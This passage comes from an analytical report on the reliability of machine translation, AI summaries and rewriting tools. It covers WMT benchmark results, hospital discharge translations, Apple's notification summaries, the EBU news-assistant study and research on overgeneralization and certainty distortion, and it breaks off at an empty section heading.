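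A lack of training text affects weaker systems most. The systems that people judged scored between 70.5 and 88.4 in Chinese, but between 10.5 and 77.6 in Icelandic, which has far fewer speakers. Claude 4 scored only 47.8 in Icelandic. Almost any of these systems would have given a Chinese reader a decent translation, so the choice of system mattered much more for Icelandic readers.

Automatic scores were an unreliable guide to translation quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in Egyptian Arabic by automatic metrics, some of which its developers had used in training, but human raters scored it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote formal standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that several metrics can't detect. Wu and colleagues later checked whether common metrics could pick the best of eight WMT25 translations of the same text. In Chinese, the best of these metrics chose correctly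 about 18% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for random guessing. Large language models used as judges did somewhat better, choosing correctly up to 22% of the time in Chinese and 37% in Russian.

All of the systems in the table are more than a year old. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and added instructions about formality and emotional style. Tencent's team used two judge models to score current systems on 20 of these pairs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.6, Qwen3.8-Max 91.3, GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. The judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and an older Qwen model, so the order could reflect a bias toward familiar wording. A third judge, from OpenAI, also put the two Chinese models ahead, by about two points.

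The same tests suggest that the strongest models now translate many smaller languages nearly as well as widely supported ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 95 on translation between English and 31 widely supported languages, and about the same for 64 less common ones. Microsoft Translator fell from 89 to 79, and Volcano Translator, a Chinese commercial service, fell from 86 to 52. The high scores should be treated with caution because the test sentences have been public since 2022, so models may have encountered them in training, and because judge models are weaker in small languages. Cohere's developers found that training their model to score well with such a judge made it worse in a few of these languages.

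### Medical, legal and asylum texts

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that families had taken home from Seattle Children's Hospital. They split 34 sets of instructions into 148 sections, which professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated into four languages. Other translators scored each version without knowing its source. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

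| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections with such an error, professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation of an instruction to check a nasogastric tube's position before each feeding called it a "test tube". Another translated "changes in sensation", which patients were told to expect after surgery, as "changes in poetry". A third kept "I do not feel good" from an action plan but left out the instruction to take rescue medication. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), each of these could count as one major error, although the first and third could injure a child and the second would mostly confuse the parents.

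A patient reads the whole instruction set, and 24% of the Spanish sets translated by AI had at least one clinically impactful error, compared with 12% of those translated by professionals. With only 34 sets, chance could explain this difference. For Somali, the figures were 97% and 32%.

The hospital chose the Azure tool, a dedicated translation system, over a large language model partly because its staff worried that a language model would invent text. That choice may have made the translations less accurate, but the study can't show whether it did. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, medical translators reviewed instructions in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese and found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations. ChatGPT-4 scored about the same as Google Translate overall and clearly higher only in Albanian.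 Neither result describes the models of late 2026, which a hospital would have to test on its own documents.

The legal tests at WMT25 provide less evidence about consequences. In one, researchers used many systems to translate 5,000 English legal sentences into Hindi and scored the results with six automatic metrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Llama 4 Maverick did best, but such metrics don't show whether "shall" became "may" in a contract. Another test checked Icelandic terms from the agreement that links Iceland to the EU's single market. GPT-4.1 tied for second among the machine systems in the general Icelandic ranking but came tenth on these terms, so a lawyer can't safely assume that the best general translator is also the best with defined terms.

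Even a small error can matter in asylum cases, because officials check an applicant's statements for contradictions. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected a Pashto speaker's claim because her written statement didn't match her interviews. An automated tool had changed "I" to "we", which made it seem that other people were with her during an event she said she had gone through alone. An MQM rater who saw only that sentence might well have called the pronoun a minor error.

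### Whether models soften insults, threats and distress

Translation can weaken threats and expressions of distress. A landlord's "You'll regret it if you call the police" can become "It would be better not to call the police", which keeps the advice but removes most of the threat and, with it, the tenant's reason to seek help. *Ya no puedo más* can express despair, but "I can't do any more" sounds like a refusal to take on extra work.

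There is good reason to suspect that general-purpose models do this, because developers train them to be polite and avoid abusive language, and that training could carry over to text they are only supposed to convey. The 2025 WMT scores can't show whether they do, because the organizers removed explicit and otherwise inappropriate material to spare the human translators.

WMT25 tested a milder kind of emotion with a set of English Reddit posts containing spellings such as "mooooorreeee". Systems varied widely in how much they standardized the text. Some copied the stretched English word, and the automatic metric sometimes rewarded them for it. In the 2026 competition, systems had to reproduce slang, stretched words and punctuation like "WHAT?!?!" only when an instruction requested it. If an email app gives no such instruction, the translation may sound calmer than what the sender wrote.

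Error counts are poorly suited to detecting whether a model softens messages in translation, since a rater can accept each softer word. A better test would have one group rate how threatening or desperate the original messages are, and another group rate the translations without seeing the originals. If the translations were consistently rated lower, the model would be softening the messages, even if no sentence contained an obvious error.

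### Live speech translation

Transcribing speech adds errors before translation starts. Most WMT25 systems worked from automatic transcripts of short video clips, and the best Italian system scored 72 on them, compared with 83 to 87 on the other kinds of text. Those systems had the whole clip, while a live translator has to start before the speaker finishes.

Suppose a German patient says *Ich nehme die blauen Tabletten seit Montag nicht mehr*, which is "I take the blue tablets since Monday no longer" in the German word order. A system that starts speaking after three or four words will probably say "I've been taking the blue tablets" before the negation arrives. It can wait for the end of each sentence, which slows the conversation, or predict the rest and sometimes have to correct itself. Software can replace the words on a screen, but if the translation is spoken, the doctor has already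 heard them and may be writing them down.

Translation can also lose the speaker's tone. Many systems turn speech into text, translate the text, and read the result aloud, but *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) notes that speech can carry expression that text alone cannot. In Spanish, *Tomó las dos pastillas* can mean "You took both tablets" or "Did you take both tablets?" depending on the speaker's intonation. The transcript shows the difference only if the software adds the right punctuation. The program that transcribed the WMT25 clips almost never punctuated Japanese, so the organizers had to run a second model to add the punctuation. Systems that translate directly from audio to audio can avoid transcription, but they still have to decide when to start translating.

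Live translation has an advantage over a translated letter because the two people can check with each other. A doctor who hears something odd can ask the patient to repeat the dose. But a mistranslation that sounds plausible, such as "I've been taking the blue tablets," gives the doctor no reason to ask.

### A false report of a death

In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta automatically translated the post into an announcement of his own death (Orie, *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*). *Meta Apologises to Karnataka CM Over Translation Glitch Declaring Him 'Dead'* (Majumdar, 2025) quotes the English text, which begins "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B."

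The translation kept nearly all of the content, including his last respects to the actress, but misidentified who had died. Kannada puts a description such as "who passed away yesterday" before the noun it describes, and the tool apparently attached the description to the name before it instead of the actress after it. The garbled grammar was a sign to readers that something was wrong, but a more fluent system could have made the same mistake in a natural sentence.

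Siddaramaiah's media adviser complained to Meta, and the chief minister publicly warned citizens that translations on such platforms are often inaccurate. The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) quotes his concern that errors in official communication are especially dangerous. Meta apologized and said it had fixed the problem. He could get a correction within days because he was famous and the false report of his death was easy to disprove, but a tenant whose message a tool had mistranslated might never find out.

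### Compared with no interpreter at all

For many people, the alternative to machine translation is no translation or a late one. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* notes that most patients who prefer a language other than English still get their instructions in English, and that clinicians who try to translate them often turn informally to Google Translate. Professional translation of a document can take days, according to Martos and colleagues, by which time a patient may have taken the wrong dose many times. For Elena, an immediate Spanish translation with about as many dangerous errors as a professional one is much better than a letter she can't read.

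The Somali results call for a different judgment. A parent who receives an English letter knows that she doesn't understand it, and may phone the clinic or find a neighbor who reads English, but she may follow a faulty Somali letter without checking it. The AI's Somali scored only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many readers would have noticed that something was wrong. If a newer model wrote more fluently but still made the errors, its letters could be more dangerous.

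US rules require a human to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential. That is sensible for a dosage, but it doesn't protect the patient if a hospital has no reviewer available and sends the letter in English. For a Spanish-speaking family, the hospital could immediately send a clearly labeled machine translation, with the English attached and a phone number to call, and have a translator correct it the same day. For a Somali-speaking family, if the hospital's tool is like the one in Seattle, it would be safer to have an interpreter phone them.

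Editing a draft may also produce better translations than starting from scratch. In the automatic ranking of WMT26 entries in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), human translations made by editing a draft had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those written from scratch. The metric may favor text that began as machine output, so the true advantage could be smaller. Translating the letter back into English can help staff who don't read Somali spot a missing "not", but it can't replace a reviewer who reads the language.

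## What summaries omit, invent and overstate

A summarizer has to drop most of a text, while a translator can try to keep all of it. A summary may also contain invented details, credit a statement to the wrong person, apply a finding to too many people, or make the finding sound more certain than it is.

### Omission

Summaries tend to lose caveats, as Lee and colleagues found with company filings, and they can also be selective about which details of a person they keep. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, summarizes notifications, messages and emails with a small language model that runs on the device. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes tests in which the nonprofit gave this model 200 invented news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions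 of devices unprompted* reports that the researchers wrote four versions of each story and had the model summarize each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

Leaving out "white" or "Hispanic" is a reasonable way to shorten one story. But someone who reads hundreds of these summaries will see ethnicity mentioned much more often when the person isn't white, and may come to think it matters more in those stories. A checker who compares a single summary with its source would find nothing wrong, because the bias appears only across many summaries.

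A second test used 200 real BBC headlines. The summaries kept women's first names in 80% of cases and men's in 69%. This is weaker evidence, because the headlines were about different people, and a famous politician may need only a surname.

### Invented detail

When a message leaves something open, a summary may fill the gap with a guess. AI Forensics built more than 70,000 short scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. An invented example is "The surgeon argued with the nurse because she was late." In 77% of the summaries, the model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, compared with about half if it had guessed at random.

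Another 900 scenarios covered traits such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The model invented a connection in 15% of these, and 72% of those connections matched a stereotype. In one scenario, one of two clients had tested positive for something, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client.

AppleInsider, a news site about Apple products, objects that the researchers wrote these messages to be ambiguous and that real messages may not contain such pronouns. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are artificial. The objection is a good reason not to treat 77% as an everyday error rate, because people usually make clear whom they mean or the recipient already knows. The researchers also reached the model through Apple's tools for app developers, so Apple's own notification feature might behave differently.

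But the objection doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, because those stories stated the ethnicity. It also can't explain why Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third the size of Apple's, invented a connection in 6% of the same ambiguous scenarios, while Apple's did so in 15%.

### False headlines on iPhones

Apple's summaries had already misreported real news. In December 2024, an iPhone condensed several BBC alerts into one line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, was alive and in custody. According to the technology magazine T3, the rest of the line covered a Syrian mother's hopes about Assad and a police raid in South Korea. Only the first of the three items was wrong, but it appeared next to the BBC's logo, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported it.

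Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, noted a different error, in which the feature turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". The summary kept the name and the topic, but without the word "warrant" it described an arrest that had not happened.

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024 but got no response until January 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple then promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this did not go far enough, and after another error, in a summary of *Washington Post* alerts, Apple turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Human editors cannot meet that standard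 either, so it would be more useful to know how often the summaries are wrong.

Apple brought the feature back for testers in July 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose which app categories to summarize, and that news summaries would appear in italics and be labeled as Apple Intelligence's work. Users who chose news also saw a warning in red, which AppleInsider quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The other categories, including personal messages, had no such warning.

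Apple later enabled news summaries for everyone in iOS 26. A month afterward, 9to5Mac, another Apple news site, wrote that they seemed to be performing better than before, but it did not measure their performance.

The label is useful because it shows readers that the BBC did not write the line. The warning is less useful because readers can verify a summary only by opening the original, which they use summaries to avoid. For news, a simpler solution would be to show one or two original headlines and the number of remaining ones, since a headline is already an editor's summary of the story.

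### Errors and wrong attribution in answers about the news

A chatbot that answers questions about the news has to find sources as well as condense them, and it can credit a claim to the wrong one. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of four assistants. In May and June 2025, they asked 30 shared questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and added their own local questions. The reviewers did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

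The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. In total, 81% had at least one problem when minor ones are included.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
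| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Each assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. Gemini's total was so high because it often gave no source or cited one that did not support the claim. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%.

Some answers contained outdated information. One Copilot answer listed Francis as the current Pope but also gave the date of his death. Other answers changed the meaning of a source. One Perplexity answer described surrogacy as prohibited by Czech law, which neither prohibits nor permits it.

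Some answers put words in quotation marks that the speaker had never said. Among 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with them. The BBC had quoted a union leader as saying that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept roughly the same meaning but changed her words, quoting her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

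The meaning also changed in another answer. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity wrote that they "remain unmet", which turned a refusal to bargain into a judgment about Türkiye.

An AI assistant can also quote words accurately but attribute them to the wrong person. Ukraine's economy minister called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky. Gemini took a claim about Elon Musk from a satirical radio sketch and presented it as information from Radio France. Such errors can damage the reputation of a broadcaster that made no mistake.

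The 45% figure may partly reflect the study's design. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing failures. The reviewers also worked for organizations that compete with these assistants for readers. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

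In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

When the study came out, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat it on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so a later round had probably not appeared by then. The same article reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news.

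*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer test with a different task, using questions that NPR and the company NewsGuard built around false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbot results are encouraging, but a system that recognizes a well-known falsehood can still misquote a source.

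### Overgeneralization

Overgeneralization means stating a finding for a wider group or range of cases than the source does. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it had any of three features:

- It was a generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people it applied to.
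- It was in the present tense, so that "the drug reduced pain" became "the drug reduces pain".
- It recommended an action, such as prescribing a therapy, where the source only described a result.

In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took dulaglutide weekly at one of two doses. Over 26 weeks, the drug improved their blood sugar control more than a placebo did, but it had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in such patients, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo. A doctor might reasonably prescribe the drug after reading either the abstract or the summary, but she could learn only from the abstract that the evidence covers 26 weeks.

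Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the percentage of summaries that contained a broad conclusion minus the percentage of the original 100 medical abstracts that did. For example, 93 of Llama's summaries with the accuracy prompt contained one, compared with 20 of the abstracts, a difference of 73 percentage points.

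| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's best-known result, that the worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from the first three rows. The researchers tested two more recent models with the simple prompt only. ChatGPT-4.5 scored 21 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20. Most of the newer models did worse than those from 2023 and early 2024, but none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

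The measure is strict, because a change from past to present tense is enough to count as overgeneralizing. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat each day, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would have drawn the broader conclusion from the original sentence anyway. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified, but they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the conclusion the scientists chose to draw. That is reasonable for a doctor, but she could judge the danger better if the score counted changed verbs separately from missing doses.

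The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 83% of the AI summaries would have (odds of 4.85 to 1). That is a large difference, though not a fivefold one. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

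### Certainty distortion

A summary can describe the right patients but state claims about them with more certainty than the source does. This is a form of certainty distortion, a change between source and output in how confidently a claim is expressed. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The model Qwen3 paraphrased the report to say that the disease was the cause, which could lead a clinician to start treatment too soon.

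If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for one rewrite is

δ = *c*(output) − *c*(source)

A positive δ means that the claim became more certain, and a negative δ means that it became less so. The certainty distortion rate over *N* rewrites is the share with any change:

CD = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[δ ≠ 0]

Suppose a model rewrites ten sentences, making four more certain and two less certain. It has changed the certainty of 60% of the sentences, and has raised it twice as often as it has lowered it.

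Single sentences are hard to score for certainty, so the researchers had a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare each source with its rewrite. The model saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was which, and chose one of five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If it chose the source once and the rewrite once, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

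To validate the judge, they had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge was therefore at least as good as one human rater. But agreement among the people was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so many of the smaller shifts are a matter of opinion. The headline rates include both slight and clear shifts.

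Five fairly small or older models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. When the models paraphrased the scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. When they rewrote the findings as news for the *New York Times*, up to 75% did. The models often replaced a hedge with a phrase like "Scientists have discovered". Rates for the radiology sentences were lower, between 12.5% and 38%.

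Most of the models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. Tentative sentences have more room to become certain, but this explains only part of the difference. Four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

The researchers then tested larger models from the same companies on two of the tasks. The table includes the smaller versions for comparison.

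| Model | Findings as news: any change | Findings as news: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: any change | Radiology paraphrase: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44% | 23% | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 40% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 40% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
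| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

Larger Claude models were better at news, but size made little difference elsewhere. GPT-5.4 had the opposite bias in news, where it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. GPT-5.4-mini scored best on both tasks, but it was also the judge. A different automatic method ranked the three GPT models in the same order, which makes bias in the judging less likely, though it doesn't settle how they compare with Claude and Gemini. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models, whose rates could be quite different.

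All of these figures are for single sentences, while people usually summarize whole documents. For 500 full abstracts, Belem and colleagues found that 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and that increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Changes were much less common than for single sentences, but the bias toward certainty was stronger. This test comes closest to what a user would do with a paper, but the result is provisional because people have not validated the judge's assessments of documents.

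Errors can also build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Radiology reports contain about three times as many hedging words per hundred words as the scientific findings, which may give a model more to remove at each step. Errors could build up in the same way in a patient's record passed from one tool to the next, or in an agent's repeated summaries of its own history.

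### Why models overstate

One possible cause is that models treat scientific claims as more reliable than they are. In the survey in *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific conclusions more highly than scientists or laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic wording for reporting science, while people clearly disliked it.

Belem and colleagues tested whether a model's own assessment of a claim predicts how it changes the wording, and found no meaningful correlation. A model seems about as likely to strengthen a finding it rates as doubtful as one it rates as true. This fits better with another explanation they offer, that models imitate the style of a genre. Science journalism tends to sound confident, while radiologists have established ways of expressing doubt, so a model that has learned both styles would distort news rewrites more than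 medical ones. The data show this pattern, but they don't prove that imitation causes it.

Another possible cause is the stage of training in which people choose between answers, since they may prefer a confident answer to a careful one. Neither research team tested this directly.

### Exaggeration by press officers and journalists

People exaggerate science too. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases from leading British universities and found that 40% gave more direct advice than the study they described. A third turned a correlation into a cause. When a press release overstated the advice, 58% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 17% when it did not. Belem and colleagues put the general rate of exaggeration in human science communication at around 30%.

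They also ran their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the five models' rewrites. The comparison is loose because the journalists had not received the models' instructions and may have had other information about the study. Still, the difference makes it hard to argue that the models only reproduce what journalists do.

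The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* supports the same conclusion, but the *Journal Watch* writers are medical experts with no reason to promote a study. A university press office wants attention for its researchers, so an AI summary might well be more careful than its press release. Neither team compared AI summaries with press releases, though that comparison is more relevant to readers who don't have access to an expert summary.

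### Whether a lower temperature helps

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. If a model gives the next fragment *i* a probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature *T* it uses

*pᵢ*(*T*) = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model chooses between whole phrases and gives "reduces" a probability of 45%, "may reduce" 40% and "seems to reduce" 15%. At a temperature of 1, the model uses those probabilities. At 0.5, "reduces" rises to about 53% and "seems to reduce" falls to 6%. At 0, the model writes "reduces" every time because it always picks the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding.

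Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with sampling at temperature 1 with the least likely options excluded. Most of the increase came from making claims sound more certain.

These results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. If "The drug reduced pain in our 60 patients" becomes "The drug may reduce pain," the claim becomes both broader and less certain. A setting could therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The tasks and models also differed, as Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarize whole abstracts, while Belem and colleagues had newer models rewrite single sentences.

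The example also shows how a lower temperature could help one model and harm another. If "may reduce" were the most likely option, greedy decoding would keep the hedge every time. A low temperature makes the model choose its most likely wording more often, so it helps only if that wording stays close to the source. To test whether the two errors move in opposite directions, researchers would have to generate summaries at several temperatures and score each one for both errors.

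Most people can't use this remedy, because chatbot apps rarely let them change the temperature. A hospital that builds its own summarizer can change it, but it should test the setting on its own documents first.

### Whether better instructions help

In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost twice as high when the prompt asked for accuracy as with the simple prompt. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its figure fell from 11 percentage points to 4 with the accuracy prompt.

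More specific instructions worked better for Belem and colleagues. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction to avoid unsupported content, and then one to keep the original level of certainty. With all three, the distortion rate fell from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally, and only the third removed most of the bias toward inflation.

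A user who wants a faithful summary of a study should therefore probably list what it must keep, such as the hedges, the kind of patients, the dose and the length of the trial. No one has shown that such a list prevents overgeneralization, but it takes little effort to try.

Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers have their systems silently add an instruction to report results in the past tense. That would certainly improve scores on their test, but it might help readers much less, because "dulaglutide was safe and effective" still omits the doses and the 26 weeks.

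They also suggested using Claude to summarize science, but that advice has not held up well. Claude models overgeneralized least in 2025, but when Belem and colleagues measured certainty in news rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened claims about twice as often as GPT-5.4. A model that avoids one kind of overstatement may be prone to another, so choosing a model based on a single test is risky.

Even with all three instructions, about 40% of the rewrites in Belem and colleagues' tests differed from the source in certainty. The errors were more evenly split between too much and too little certainty, but that doesn't help an individual reader. If one summary makes a weak warning sound definite and another makes a firm warning sound optional, both patients get the wrong advice, even though the errors cancel out on average. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and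 rejecting those that change the certainty. This targets the right problem, although automatic checkers can miss an altered qualifier.

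## Rewriting messages before they are sent or read

A summary shortens what someone else wrote, while a rewriting tool changes a message that will go out under the user's own name. Suppose Elena writes this to her clinic (in Spanish, given here in English):

> I rang five times this week and nobody picked up!! I think you may have given me the wrong tablets. I'm scared to take them.

She asks her assistant to polish it, and gets this:

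> I have had some difficulty reaching your team this week. I believe I received the wrong tablets, and I would appreciate your guidance at your earliest convenience.

The new version is more polite, and the clinic may answer it more kindly. But it reduces five unanswered calls to "some difficulty", and it drops "may", which makes the accusation sound more certain. Summaries can distort certainty in the same way. The new version also leaves out Elena's fear, which hinted that she has stopped taking her medicine. A nurse who sorts the mail by urgency could reasonably leave this message until Monday.

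An instruction to "polish" a text doesn't specify which features are faults. Two exclamation marks are a fault in a job application, but in a plea for help they convey urgency. A model that applies the same standard to both will sometimes remove part of the message.

### An experiment with 100 writers

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked, while the other 45 had to write alone. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or doing neither.

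The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who had the model write much of their essay than among those who wrote alone. For example, if 30% of the essays by people who wrote alone had been neutral, the share among heavy users would have been about 51%.

But the people with access chose how much to use the model. Of these 55 people, 28 had it generate little or none of their text, and the other 27 were the heavy users. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more likely both to have the model write the essay and to end up with a neutral one, so the rise of nearly 70% is weak evidence about how many opinions the model changed. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem, because those groups were assigned at random.

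Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. The heavy users may not have cared much about an essay written for a paid study. People would probably care more about a letter to a friend, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Human and model revisions of the same essays

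A second study by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech, and of emotional words, by less than 5%. When given a general instruction to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. They also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

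Some revisions changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude, told to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America is not ready. It dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which now contradicts the conclusion.

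The student revisions are a useful but imperfect comparison. A student who has already finished an essay may change as little as possible, even when the expert asked for better evidence, so some of the models' larger changes could be what the expert wanted.

The study's best-known claim is that models change the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. In the main comparison, however, the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that rewrote an argument may have been following those comments. The measured shift under the grammar instruction was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini with the comments, but only 0.010 to 0.013, depending on the model, without them.

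The researchers' label "minimal" is also misleading, because the instruction told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". That asks for a new essay of similar length, so the large changes it produced, including a 31% to 56% drop in pronouns, don't show that models ignore requests for a light edit. A user who asks only for grammar corrections will probably get a text much closer to the original, although a single reversed comparison would still distort its meaning.

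### What the distance between embeddings can show

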